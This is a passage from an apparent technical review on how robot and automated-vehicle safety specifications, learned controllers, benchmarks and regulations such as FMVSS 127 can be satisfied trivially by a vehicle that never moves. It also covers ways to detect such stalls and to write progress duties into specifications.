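*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) draws on earlier findings that symmetry causes such stalls. Its detector measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity to tell whether they are heading for each other. Slowing one robot, for example, breaks the symmetry and lets the other go first. The filter in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla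 and Ioannou, 2026) includes a preference for which robot yields.

### Rewards that make waiting the best policy

A filter gets a vehicle stuck because of geometry, but a learned controller can get stuck because of how its rewards add up. In *reinforcement learning*, software learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards, with the aim of getting the highest average total.

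Suppose an engineer gives the learning software, or *agent*, +1 for crossing the intersection, −100 for a crash and 0 for waiting. If the probability of a crash is p, an attempt to cross earns on average

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p.

Waiting earns 0, so crossing pays only if p is below 1 in 101, or about 0.99%.

A trained agent could do much better than that, but an untrained agent that crashes in one attempt in five loses 19.2 points per attempt on average and soon learns to wait. Once it always waits, it gets no more experience of crossing, so it never finds out that practice would have made crossing worthwhile. With enough practice it might crash once in a thousand attempts and gain 0.9 points per attempt on average. Even an agent that has never crashed also needs about 300 crossings before it can be 95% sure that p is below the threshold.

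The obvious remedy is to penalize waiting. If never crossing loses 0.5 points, crossing is better when 1 − 101p > −0.5, so the threshold for p rises to 1.5/101, or about 1.5%. In general, a total waiting penalty of w gives a threshold of (1 + w)/101. A penalty of 0.05 points a second over a 60-second run gives w = 3 and a threshold of about 4%.

The penalty for waiting gets the car moving by making it accept a higher risk of a crash. It improves the agent's driving only indirectly, by keeping it practising. If the penalty has no time limit, the total for waiting forever is unlimited, so even a very dangerous crossing becomes preferable. The calculation also treats the choice as "now or never". An agent that can wait for a better gap has good reason to accept a small penalty, and a well-chosen penalty would still make that wait worthwhile.

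### Constrained learning

The figure of −100 is arbitrary, and an engineer may find it easier to say how many crashes are acceptable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to set such a limit. The agent receives a reward r for progress and a separate cost c for each violation, and it must maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d.

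Many algorithms solve this by giving violations a price λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent learns with the reward r − λc, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← λ + η·(J − d),

where J is the cost that the current policy incurs and η is a step size. If the policy violates the limit, the price goes up. If it stays under the limit, the price goes down. The fixed penalty of −100 amounts to a price that stays at 100.

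Raising the crash penalty λ in proportion to how far the crash rate exceeds its limit can teach an agent to stay still. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a safe crossing, crashes in 5% of its attempts, and may crash in at most 0.1% of runs. With a step size of 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.001) = 0.49 per round. Attempting to cross earns 0.95 − 0.05λ on average, which becomes negative once λ exceeds 19. If λ starts at zero, the agent has about 39 rounds to improve before waiting, which earns nothing, becomes the better policy.

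If the agent starts to wait, it stops crashing, and the penalty falls by only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 per round, so one round of increase takes 49 rounds to undo. If the agent is slow to change and keeps crossing for 20 rounds after the penalty has passed 19, the penalty takes nearly a thousand rounds to come back down. By then the agent may no longer try to cross, and a lower penalty has no effect if the agent gathers no new experience of crossing.

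Even a perfect algorithm would produce a nearly inactive car here if the agent's skill did not improve. With a crash rate of 5% per attempt, the car can stay within the 0.1% limit only by attempting a crossing in at most one run in 50 and waiting otherwise. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such constraints may have to choose at random in this way. They assume that at least one policy satisfies the limits, and at an intersection, always waiting usually does.

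### Shields that leave only one action

A *shield* restricts which actions a learning agent may choose, during and after training. It prevents violations instead of penalising them, so the agent doesn't have to crash to learn. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) constructs a shield for problems in which the engineer knows the probabilities that govern safety and sets a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

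Their method first calculates, for every state, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It then gives each state a "safety level", the risk that the agent may still take from there on. The agent may choose an action only if the expected safety level of the next state is at most the current level. Every policy that obeys the shield keeps the total risk within p. They also prove that the best policy under the shield is as good as the best safe policy, up to a small calculation error, so the shield lowers the best achievable performance barely more than the specification itself does.

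But the specification may require the car to wait. If waiting at the stop line is harmless, the lowest achievable risk there is zero. Suppose that, in the engineer's model, crossing carries a risk of at least 0.5% because other drivers occasionally hit the car whatever it does. If the permitted risk p is zero, the shield removes crossing from the available actions and leaves only waiting, the *null action*. A reward for progress can't change this, because the agent has no other action to choose. If p is 0.1%, the agent may cross in at most one run out of five and must wait forever in the others.

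This kind of stop is harder to escape than the one at the disc. At the disc, the filter permits sideways moves, so a learning agent whose reward favours progress could learn to propose one and get past the obstacle. When the filter permits only the null action, the engineer has to change the limit or the model.

A limit on total risk can also leave a car stuck. Suppose each intersection crossing carries a risk of 0.01%, and the limit p is 0.1% over a run that never ends. After about ten crossings, the car reaches the limit and must stay where it is for good. An engineer can avoid this by setting a new limit for every trip, but the risk over the car's lifetime then grows with the number of trips.

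## How can one tell a trivially safe system from a useful one?

A car that has used up its permitted risk and parked for good satisfies its specification just as a car that is still making trips does, so an engineer has to examine the formula, the controller or the tests to tell them apart.

### Replacing parts of the formula

A *model checker* is a program that searches every trace of a model for one that violates a temporal-logic formula. If it finds one, it prints that trace. Otherwise, it reports only that the formula holds, which may mean very little.

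The formula G(request → F acknowledge) requires that an acknowledgement eventually follow every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies it, even if the part that sends acknowledgements is broken. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a formula is true because its "if" condition never occurs.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates a definition by Beer and colleagues. A formula φ is vacuous in one of its parts, ψ, on a given model if replacing ψ with any other formula does not change whether the model satisfies the formula.

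Nobody can try every replacement, but one is enough if ψ occurs only once in φ. In the example, the harder F acknowledge is to satisfy, the harder the whole formula is to satisfy, and the hardest replacement of all is "false". The check then takes three steps:

1. Ask the model checker whether G(request → F acknowledge) holds. Suppose it does.
2. Replace F acknowledge with "false" and ask again. The new formula, G(request → false), means that no request ever occurs.
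3. If the new formula also holds, the yes in step 1 was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker prints a trace that contains a request. Since the original formula holds, an acknowledgement follows that request, so the trace is an example of the rule at work.

The same check works at the intersection if the rule has a condition. Suppose the rule is G(enter → F[0,10] clear), meaning that whenever the car enters the intersection, it leaves within ten seconds. If the car never enters, G(enter → false) is also true, so the check reports a vacuous pass. Passive safety, which counts only collisions while the robot is moving, also fails the check on a parked robot, because after the replacement the formula requires only that the speed is always zero.

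However, vacuity detection does not flag the plain rule G ¬collision, even when the car never moves. Replacing "collision", the rule's only variable part, with "true" gives G ¬true, which no trace satisfies. The verdict changes, so the rule is not vacuous. Vacuity detection finds a motionless car only if the rule has an "if" part that the car would have to move to meet. An engineer can add such a rule as a probe, for instance "if the car enters, the gap is at least six seconds", and check whether it passes vacuously. But a single entry on a single trace is enough to keep the probe from passing vacuously, so this check also misses the car that waits 65 minutes for a 500-metre gap.

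Vacuous passes have been common in at least one field, hardware verification. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote Beer and colleagues, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Without a check for vacuity, even specialists could have taken these passes as good news. The figure reflects one laboratory's experience with circuits nearly thirty years ago, and the rate for vehicle rules may be higher or lower.

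The definition of vacuity is less reliable when a part of the formula occurs more than once. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example "if p is true now, it will be true at the next step", where adding an unrelated variable to the model can change the verdict from vacuous to not vacuous. They propose a stricter definition that such changes cannot affect, and show that for several useful classes of formula the check is no harder than ordinary model checking.

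### Requirements that no car can fail

Some formulas are empty before anyone brings in a model. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate sentences into formulas. One sentence required that at some time in the first 30 seconds the vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant wrote

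F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100).

A parked car satisfies this formula. Its speed is zero at the start, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true, and "eventually" requires the implication to be true at only one moment. A car that drives faster than 100 for the whole 30 seconds also satisfies the formula, because the "then" part is true at the start. No car can violate it. The mistake is a single symbol, the arrow, and replacing it with "and" makes the parked car fail.

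Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that looks for such errors by checking whether the formula is always true or never true, whether one requirement already follows from the others, and whether some part has no effect on the result. These checks need only the text of the requirement, but they miss errors that depend on what the system does, so the tool also checks recorded test traces. One of their requirements says that if the speed exceeds 100 in the first 30 seconds, the engine must stay above 4,000 revolutions per minute for the next 40. Any test in which the car does not exceed 100 in those first 30 seconds passes, and the tool marks the pass as vacuous so that the engineer can discard it or write a test in which the car goes faster.

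In synthesis, where an algorithm computes the controller from the specification, a vacuous requirement can be harmless. Heim and Dimitrova (2024), in *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, call a requirement vacuous if the others already imply it. In one of their examples, a program must at every step either add one to a number x or set x to 10,000, and x must also be at least 10,000 infinitely often. Any program that obeys the step rule meets the second requirement, which is a liveness property. Their method detects this and drops that requirement, which leaves a safety problem that is easier to solve.

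An engineer can check whether the safety rules already guarantee progress. If they forced the car across the intersection, the requirement F clear (the car eventually clears the intersection) would be redundant and could be left out. It isn't redundant when the only safety rule is G ¬collision (the car never collides), because that rule allows the car to stay stopped.

### Running a controller that does nothing

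An easier check needs no formal logic. The engineer writes a controller that brakes to a halt and stays there, called a *null-policy baseline*, and runs it through the same proof, simulations and tests as the real one. If the baseline passes a test, then passing that test doesn't show that a controller can drive.

Suppose a suite has 200 scenarios, the null policy passes 180 and the real controller passes 188. The real controller's pass rate is 94%, but only 20 scenarios required the car to do anything except stop, and the controller passed at least 8 of these. It may have failed the other 12, or passed some of them and crashed in scenarios where a parked car was safe.

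The engineer then has to go through the 180 scenarios. Waiting is right in some of them, for example when a pedestrian is on the crossing. Those should stay in the suite, each with a second version in which the reason to wait is gone and the car must drive on. In others, the stationary car passes because of an exemption in the scoring, such as the one Tuncali and colleagues used for contact at very low speed. The engineer can also run a controller that always drives on, to find the scenarios that never require the car to stop.

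The same method works on a proof. A robot that never accelerates, for example, satisfies Mitsch and colleagues' safety theorem.

### Robots that were safe before anyone added a safety method

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, applies a similar test to research on control barrier functions. Kim writes the motion of a system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u,

where x is the state, u is the controller's input and f(x), the *drift*, is what the system does when the input is zero. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if its drift alone never takes it out of the safe set. (This is a property of the machine, unlike passive safety, which is a rule about which collisions count.) For any such system, if u = 0 is allowed, then a controller that always outputs zero is safe.

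The simplest examples have no drift. A robot whose control input is its velocity stops as soon as that input is zero. The robot that got stuck in front of the disc in the previous section was of this kind, and so are robot arms if the engineer models them as obeying velocity commands exactly. Kim criticizes papers that state a theorem for general systems and then demonstrate it on one of these. The robot avoids every collision, but almost any method would have achieved that.

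Kim tested this in simulation, with ten round obstacles in a 10-by-10-metre space and 100 random trials for each setting. One controller used a barrier function, and the other used a naive rule that the robot must not overlap an obstacle at the next instant or two.

| System | Naive rule: trials with a collision | Barrier function: trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity | 0% | 0% |
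| Arm with three joints, modelled the same way | 0% | 0% |
| Robot with inertia, which sets its acceleration | 87–93% | 0–82%, depending on tuning and top speed |

The naive rule fails on the robot with inertia because it checks only 0.02 seconds ahead. At 1 m/s, with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The barrier function accounts for speed as well as position, but only the two gentlest of its five tunings prevented collisions at every top speed. Kim adds that zero collisions doesn't prove a tuning valid. With none in 100 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

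Kim writes that gentle tuning produces a robot that will not move near obstacles even when it could do so safely. The tables report how often robots collided and how often no input satisfied the constraint, but not how many robots reached their goals. The obstacles stood still, so a robot that started at rest and never accelerated would have matched the best results for the barrier function. The comparison should therefore also report the arrival rate.

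Kim also criticizes proofs that assume their conclusion. A theorem that begins "suppose that some controller keeps the system safe" applies even to a robot touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. No real controller can save that robot, because it is closer to the wall than its braking distance. The engineer has to show that the claimed safe set contains only states from which braking, or some other available action, can still keep the system safe.

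### Detecting a stall while it happens

A monitor can also check during operation whether the vehicle is standing still. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists ways a planner can get stuck in a *grid world*, a simulated map of square cells. One is paralysis, in which the robot keeps planning but never moves. Suppose changing speed carries a penalty of 0.2 points and waiting for one planning cycle carries a penalty of 0.1. Waiting has the smaller penalty in every cycle, so the robot always waits, although after three cycles its total penalty is larger than the penalty for changing speed.

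Howard flags paralysis when three things are true over a sliding window of time:

- The number of planning cycles exceeds a threshold.
- The robot has not moved.
- The expected progress per time step is negligible.

A separate detector looks for short repeating sequences of positions, which would catch a robot that shuttles between two cells and so does move.

On a road, the paralysis detector would also go off at every long red light. Howard describes paralysis as a failure to act although actions are available, so a monitor for a car would also have to check whether the car could act. At the intersection, it could count the gaps long enough for a safe crossing that the car let pass. The car that requires a 500-metre gap lets about 105 gaps of 150 metres or more pass during its average wait, while a car at a red light lets none pass. Howard proposes the detectors with illustrations from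 the grid world, so their false alarm rate in traffic is unknown.

### Scores that hide standing still

Whether a test result shows that a car never moved depends on how the test is scored. Suppose each run at the intersection lasts two minutes, with the same traffic as before, so that one vehicle arrives every five seconds on average and a crossing takes six seconds. The table also includes a car that pulls out without looking, on the assumption that nobody brakes for it.

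| Controller | Arrives | Collides | Runs out of time | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Waits for 500 metres | 3% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Waits for 150 metres | 99% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Pulls out at once | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% |

A score based on collisions alone ranks the first three cars equal. The share of runs that end in an arrival separates them, but it ranks the motionless car below the one that crashes in 70% of its runs, which few people would accept. Collisions per kilometre is no better, because it is undefined for a car that never moves. Reporting the three outcomes side by side is clearest.

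In Kim's study of a robot among moving people, the learned controller succeeded in 80.6% of 500 runs with 20 people and collided in 19.4%. Adding a safety filter changed these figures to 89.2% and 10.8%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so it is likely that no run timed out and that the filter did not reduce collisions by freezing the robot.

Many benchmarks combine safety and progress in one score. The public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that never moves keeps a penalty factor of 1 but completes none of the route, so it scores 0.

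nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving, averages several graded measures, such as comfort, respect for the speed limit and time to collision. If four such measures counted equally and progress were one of them, a parked car could score 0.75. nuPlan therefore multiplies the average by pass-or-fail conditions, one of which is that the car covers a minimum share of the distance that the human driver covered. The parked car fails this condition and scores 0. If the human driver also waited for the whole recording, the parked car passes, as it should.

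A score that multiplies the fraction of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction can still reward stopping. Suppose a route is 12 km long, each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6, and the car commits infractions after 2, 6 and 10 km. If it finishes, it scores 0.6³, or about 0.22. If it parks just before the third infraction, it scores 10/12 × 0.6², or 0.30. A developer who tunes a controller to this score has a reason to make it stop near the end of a difficult route. A pass-or-fail condition on arrival would remove that reason, but it would also treat a car that completes 95% of the route like one that never left.

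### A regulation that tests for needless braking

Regulators face the same problem with automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR, the online edition of the federal code) requires cars to avoid contact in a range of tests. In one, the car approaches a stationary car at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. Others use a slower car, a braking car, and adult and child mannequins.

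A system that warned the driver and braked hard for every object its sensors picked up would pass all of these. The standard therefore adds two tests in which the car should drive on:

- **Steel plate.** A plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick, lies flat in the car's path.
- **Pass-through.** Two parked cars stand side by side, 4.5 metres apart, and the car drives between them.

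The car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight. The driver runs each test once without braking and once with moderate braking starting 1.1 seconds, or 24 metres, before the obstacle. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce.

The threshold limits how hard the system may brake, but not for how long. A car that slows steadily at 0.24 g from 80 km/h stops in about 105 metres, and the run begins 111 metres from the plate. A system could therefore stop the car before the plate and still pass the threshold as worded, although a tester might reject the run because the car is supposed to hold its speed.

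The two false-activation tests are also narrow. They use a single speed and a fixed layout, so a manufacturer can tune a system to them, whereas in the stationary-car test the tester may choose any speed within a range. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' magazine, mentions drivers' reports of false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, in some of which the lorry stopped completely in its lane. Standard No. 127 doesn't apply to heavy lorries, and its tests would not find similar mistakes in cars, because they exclude bridges and other overhead structures and both false-activation runs are straight.

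The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, had already included the two tests in its June 2023 proposal, which also discussed possible alternatives to them. Most of the later dispute was about the rule as a whole. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, carmakers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider. The association's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive without improving safety much. NHTSA granted parts of the petitions that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), but the changes were mainly clarifications and corrections. The association went to court in January 2025, and the court suspended the case the following month while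 the new administration reviewed the rule.

In November 2026 the standard was still in place, with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed to delay both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is only a proposed rule, open for comment for 60 days after publication.

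NHTSA's stated reason for the delay is that systems brake too little. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, they did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. But the agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. These problems are connected because making a system more sensitive in the dark will probably also make it brake unnecessarily more often. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the delay especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

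## How can progress be written into the specification?

NHTSA's steel-plate test detects needless braking in a car that is already built. An engineer can also require movement in the specification, so that a stationary car fails the proof as well as the test. This usually takes several attempts, because a clause that rules out one useless car may allow another, or require something no car could do.

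### A specification for the crossing, in stages

The ego vehicle is again waiting at its stop line to cross a one-way main road where vehicles travel at 15 m/s. It needs 4.5 seconds to clear the road, and a building limits its view to 80 metres.

The specification starts as G ¬collision, which the car satisfies by standing still. Adding the goal gives

G ¬collision ∧ F clear,

or "the car never collides, and it eventually clears the road". The motionless car now fails, but only in a proof about its program, since no finite wait violates a liveness property.

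A deadline makes the clause testable:

G ¬collision ∧ F[0,60] clear.

Whether the car satisfies the specification now depends on the traffic. If a vehicle passes every four seconds, the car never gets the 4.5 seconds it needs, and no controller can satisfy both clauses. If vehicles arrive at random, once every two seconds on average (close to the most that one lane can carry), a car that goes at the first gap of five seconds still misses the deadline in about 5% of its attempts.

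The specification joins its clauses with "and", so missing the deadline also makes the whole specification permanently false. A collision in the 61st second then doesn't change the verdict any more than another minute of waiting would.

The engineer can avoid both problems by tying the duty to the opportunity:

G(gap → F[0,2] enter).

Whenever the car can see that no vehicle will reach the crossing within five seconds, it must enter within two seconds. Traffic covers 75 metres in five seconds, which is about as far as the car can see from the line. If traffic leaves no such gap, the car may wait. If the gap is exactly five seconds long, the car has only half a second to start, because it must still avoid a collision.

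But this rule also lets the car wait for ever if it stops in the wrong place. Suppose the corner of the building is 20 metres to the side of the car and 3 metres back from the path of the traffic. A camera 4 metres from that path sees 20 × 4/(4 − 3) = 80 metres of road, but a camera 5 metres from it sees only 20 × 5/(5 − 3) = 50 metres, or 3.3 seconds of traffic. A car that stops at the second position never sees a five-second gap, so the rule never requires it to move. A vacuity check would detect this, because the "if" part is false on every trace.

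The car therefore also needs a duty to go where it can see. Let "wait" mean that the car has not yet entered, and "view" that it can see at least 75 metres along the main road:

G(wait ∧ ¬view → F[0,10] view)

G(wait ∧ view → X(view ∨ enter))

Under the first rule, a waiting car that cannot see far enough must, within ten seconds, reach a place where it can. The second rule keeps it there until it enters the road. Without this rule, a controller could roll the car forward only while a vehicle was passing and roll it back before the next gap opened. The rule G(enter → F[0,10] clear) stops the car from entering the road and parking on it.

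The ego vehicle can no longer satisfy these rules by standing still while usable gaps go by. But in some ordinary situations, no action satisfies all of them. If another car has broken down at the stop line, the ego vehicle may be unable to reach the viewpoint without hitting it or leaving its lane. If a pedestrian walks in front of the ego vehicle just as a gap opens, "enter within two seconds" conflicts with "never collide". The engineer can write an exception for each such case or decide in advance which rule the vehicle may break.

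### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* is a set of formal rules together with a ranking, in which some rules may tie or have no fixed order relative to each other. Mehdipour and colleagues credit the framework to a 2019 paper by Censi and others. The ranking of the rules also ranks the trajectories open to the car, according to which rules each one breaks. For the crossing, an engineer might choose this order:

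1. Never collide.
2. Give way to traffic with priority.
3. Having entered, clear the road within ten seconds.
4. Enter within two seconds of seeing a five-second gap.
5. Go to a place from which gaps are visible.
6. Stay in lane.
7. Accelerate gently.

When the pedestrian steps out, rule 1 takes priority over rule 4. The survey also describes a pass-or-fail test by Xiao and others (2021) that applies to the broken-down car. A trajectory fails if the car could have taken another that violates only lower-ranked rules. Waiting behind the broken-down car violates rule 5, while driving round it violates only rule 6, so waiting fails. If the engineer swaps the ranks of those two rules, the car may wait for ever.

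A ranking also deals with the missed deadline. A car that crosses late still ranks above one that crosses late and hits somebody.

However, a ranking can still leave the car stationary if the top rule has no threshold. Suppose rule 1 is "make the probability of a collision as small as possible", and crossing carries a risk of one in ten million while waiting carries none. Rule 1 then always favours waiting, so the lower rules never matter. If rule 1 is instead "keep the risk below one in a million", both options satisfy it, and rule 4 makes the car go.

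Mehdipour and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such ranked specifications, and found only a few studies of competing objectives. One way to rank the objectives is to ask people. Helou and others (2021) collected crowd-sourced judgements of driving in 92 traffic scenarios and used them to compare a rulebook with machine-learned models.

### What each form can express

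The clauses above are examples of forms that engineers use more generally. These forms differ in what someone testing a car can conclude from a finite record of driving.

| Form | Example | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? | What still satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual | F clear | Yes | No | A wait of any finite length |
| Bounded | F[0,60] clear | Yes | Yes | A car that always takes nearly a minute |
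| Recurring | G F clear | No | No | Waits that grow longer each time |
| Bounded response | G(gap → F[0,2] enter) | No | Yes | A car that never sees a gap |
| Reach-avoid | ¬collision U clear | Yes | Only by a collision | A crash after the car has cleared the road |
| Minimum speed | G(road free → v ≥ 5 m/s) | No | Yes | A car that drives round the block for ever |

The recurring form suits a taxi, which has to make one trip after another. A taxi could satisfy F clear alone by crossing one road and then parking permanently. The *reach-avoid* form requires the car to arrive and to avoid danger until then. The engineer has to keep G ¬collision to protect the car after it arrives.

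These forms also need different languages. Linear temporal logic can express "eventually" and "again and again", metric temporal logic adds time limits, and signal temporal logic adds measured quantities such as speed and distance. Mehdipour and colleagues call signal temporal logic the preferred logic for road rules. One of its main advantages is that it can measure how far a run is from satisfying a formula.

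The requirement "travel at least 20 metres within a minute" can be written as F[0,60](x ≥ 20), where x is the distance travelled. Its score is the furthest distance reached in that minute, minus 20, so a parked car gets −20 and a car that stalls after 12 metres gets −8. When two clauses are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. In the simulated tests by Tuncali and colleagues, a parked car always had a positive score, and adding this clause would lower it to −20. An optimisation program could then use the score to rank failed runs by how close they came to 20 metres.

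Researchers rarely include progress requirements when they formally verify cars. Every paper in the survey that performs formal verification has a safety specification. Planning research has more examples of progress requirements, such as a 2017 method by Vasile and others that follows a set of road rules while meeting customers' deadlines for pick-ups and drop-offs.

### Progress duties in road law

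Traffic law already forbids needless slowness. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, published nine formal rules for motorways. They drew them from the German road traffic regulation (known as the StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. One rule forbids a car to travel so slowly that it impedes the traffic:

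G(¬slow vehicle ahead → v_max − v < 15 m/s).

Here v is the vehicle's speed. Its highest allowed speed, v_max, is the lowest of several limits: the posted limit, the limit for its vehicle type, the speed from which it can stop within its field of view, and the speed from which it can slow gently for the next sign. Where no limit is posted, the formula uses a suggested speed of 36.66 m/s (132 km/h). A car on an unrestricted motorway must therefore drive faster than about 78 km/h. For a lorry with a maximum of 80 km/h, the minimum is about 26 km/h.

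The exception for a slow vehicle ahead applies to every driver in a queue except the one at the front. That driver seems the right one to hold responsible, and the cars in one lane can't all be excused by each other's slowness.

The fixed margin of 15 m/s is harder to defend outside motorways. It equals 54 km/h, so a stationary car satisfies the formula wherever v_max is lower, as it would be on a city street with a limit of 50 km/h or in thick fog. A proportional margin, such as 60% of v_max, would avoid this.

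On motorways another of the nine rules fills most of the hole:

G(¬(congestion ∨ standing vehicle ahead) → ¬standstill).

The rule allows a car to stop only in congestion or behind a stopped vehicle. "Standstill" means a speed within 0.01 m/s of zero, so a car creeping at 0.02 m/s, or 72 metres an hour, has not stopped. The written rule refers to the vehicle directly ahead, but the formula allows a stop behind any standing vehicle further along the same lane. An automated car could therefore stop a long way behind a broken-down vehicle and still satisfy the formula.

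Maierhofer and colleagues then checked the rules against more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them from drone footage of German motorways. The flow rule held for 99.79% of the vehicles, so about five broke it. No vehicle stopped, so all of them satisfied the stopping rule, but the test doesn't show whether the rule would detect a car that did stop. Drivers broke the safety rules much more often. Only 63% kept the required distance from the vehicle ahead, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed all the rules that the researchers checked. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so the data would be of little use for testing a rule about long waits.

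Two years later, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, did the same for intersections, with rules for stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. A car that never enters the intersection satisfies all five, because the stop-sign rule applies only when a car passes the line and the other four can be satisfied by not being in the intersection. The paper leaves the behaviour of cars before and within an intersection to future work, where a duty to advance and a duty to go would belong.

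About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German intersections obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most complied vacuously because they never passed a stop sign. The rate must have been lower among those that did, many of which rolled slowly over the line instead of stopping for the required three seconds.

These rules also affect what a progress clause can require. Under the priority rule, a car must leave the shared area at least one second before a vehicle with priority gets there. If the ego vehicle pulls out at 2 m/s², it takes 4.5 seconds to clear the area and so needs a 5.5-second gap. The staged rule would still require it to enter a five-second gap, which the German rule forbids. Raising the threshold to 5.5 seconds doesn't help, because the car would have to see 82.5 metres of road and can see only 80. It can satisfy both rules by pulling out at 3 m/s², which clears the road in 3.7 seconds.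 The faster start is acceptable because gentle acceleration comes last in the ranking above.

Examiners in the British driving test mark learners down for "undue hesitation", such as waiting at a junction when it is safe to go. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but repeating the same one may turn it into a serious fault, which fails the test. An engineer could similarly require that the car not skip more than two usable gaps in a row. This would allow a single misjudged gap, which the two-second rule does not.

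Words like "undue" have no exact threshold. A project involving a manufacturer, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems, described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), handled this vagueness in 111 German motorway rules by formalising each rule in two versions, one that reliably detects compliance and one that reliably detects a violation. Under a rule against undue hesitation, a vehicle that took the first usable gap would clearly comply, and one that let ten long gaps pass would clearly be in violation. A person would have to judge the cases in between.

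### A sixth rule for RSS

None of the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a car to make progress, but its designers reject the view that a careful driver changes lanes only when nobody else has to react. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) turns this position into a sixth rule, that a driver who wants to change lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

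They wrote the rules in a *deontic logic*, a logic of obligations and permissions. Temporal logic is poorly suited to expressing obligations. If G p meant "p is obligatory", every obligation would be fulfilled, because G p implies p, but drivers do break rules. Temporal logic also couldn't express what a driver ought to do after breaking a rule, because the obligation and its violation would contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The missed 60-second deadline is an example of this problem.

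The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty and represents the future as a branching tree, in which each complete branch has a numerical value. An action rules out some branches and leaves others possible. An action is optimal unless some other action beats it whatever the other agents do. A car ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Obligations therefore depend on how the designer values the branches. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the calculation by valuing each branch at the shortest time-to-collision along it. If an engineer used that value at the crossing, waiting would usually score higher than entering a road with traffic on it, and the logic would derive an obligation to wait.

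Writing out the existing rules exposed a gap in the third, "right of way is given, not taken". It forbids a car to go until the others give way but doesn't require any of them to do so, so traffic in which everybody waits complies with it. The two researchers propose adding that some car must receive the right of way. This obligation falls on the whole group of cars and doesn't specify which one goes first. A literal version of the third rule would also, oddly, require a car sliding through a junction on a wet road, unable to stop, to make everyone else give way.

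The sixth rule was harder to state. In the 2020 version, a car that wants to change lanes must not deliberately wait until somebody grants it the right of way. This is in tension with the third rule, which forbids the car to proceed without that grant. The two obligations can coexist if every optimal action leaves open some future in which the car proceeds without the right of way, and the car later avoids that future. The 2020 version calls this result counter-intuitive and acknowledges that the obligation doesn't force the car to move. A car that keeps the option of proceeding open at every step but never uses it appears to comply.

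A year later, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, changed the sixth rule into a permission, so a car no longer has to wait for ever for a perfect gap. In this logic, a permission to do something means that there is no obligation to do the opposite, so the car can drive assertively without breaking any rule. This helps an engineer whose planner freezes because it treats every imperfect gap as forbidden, but it doesn't rule out a car that stands still.

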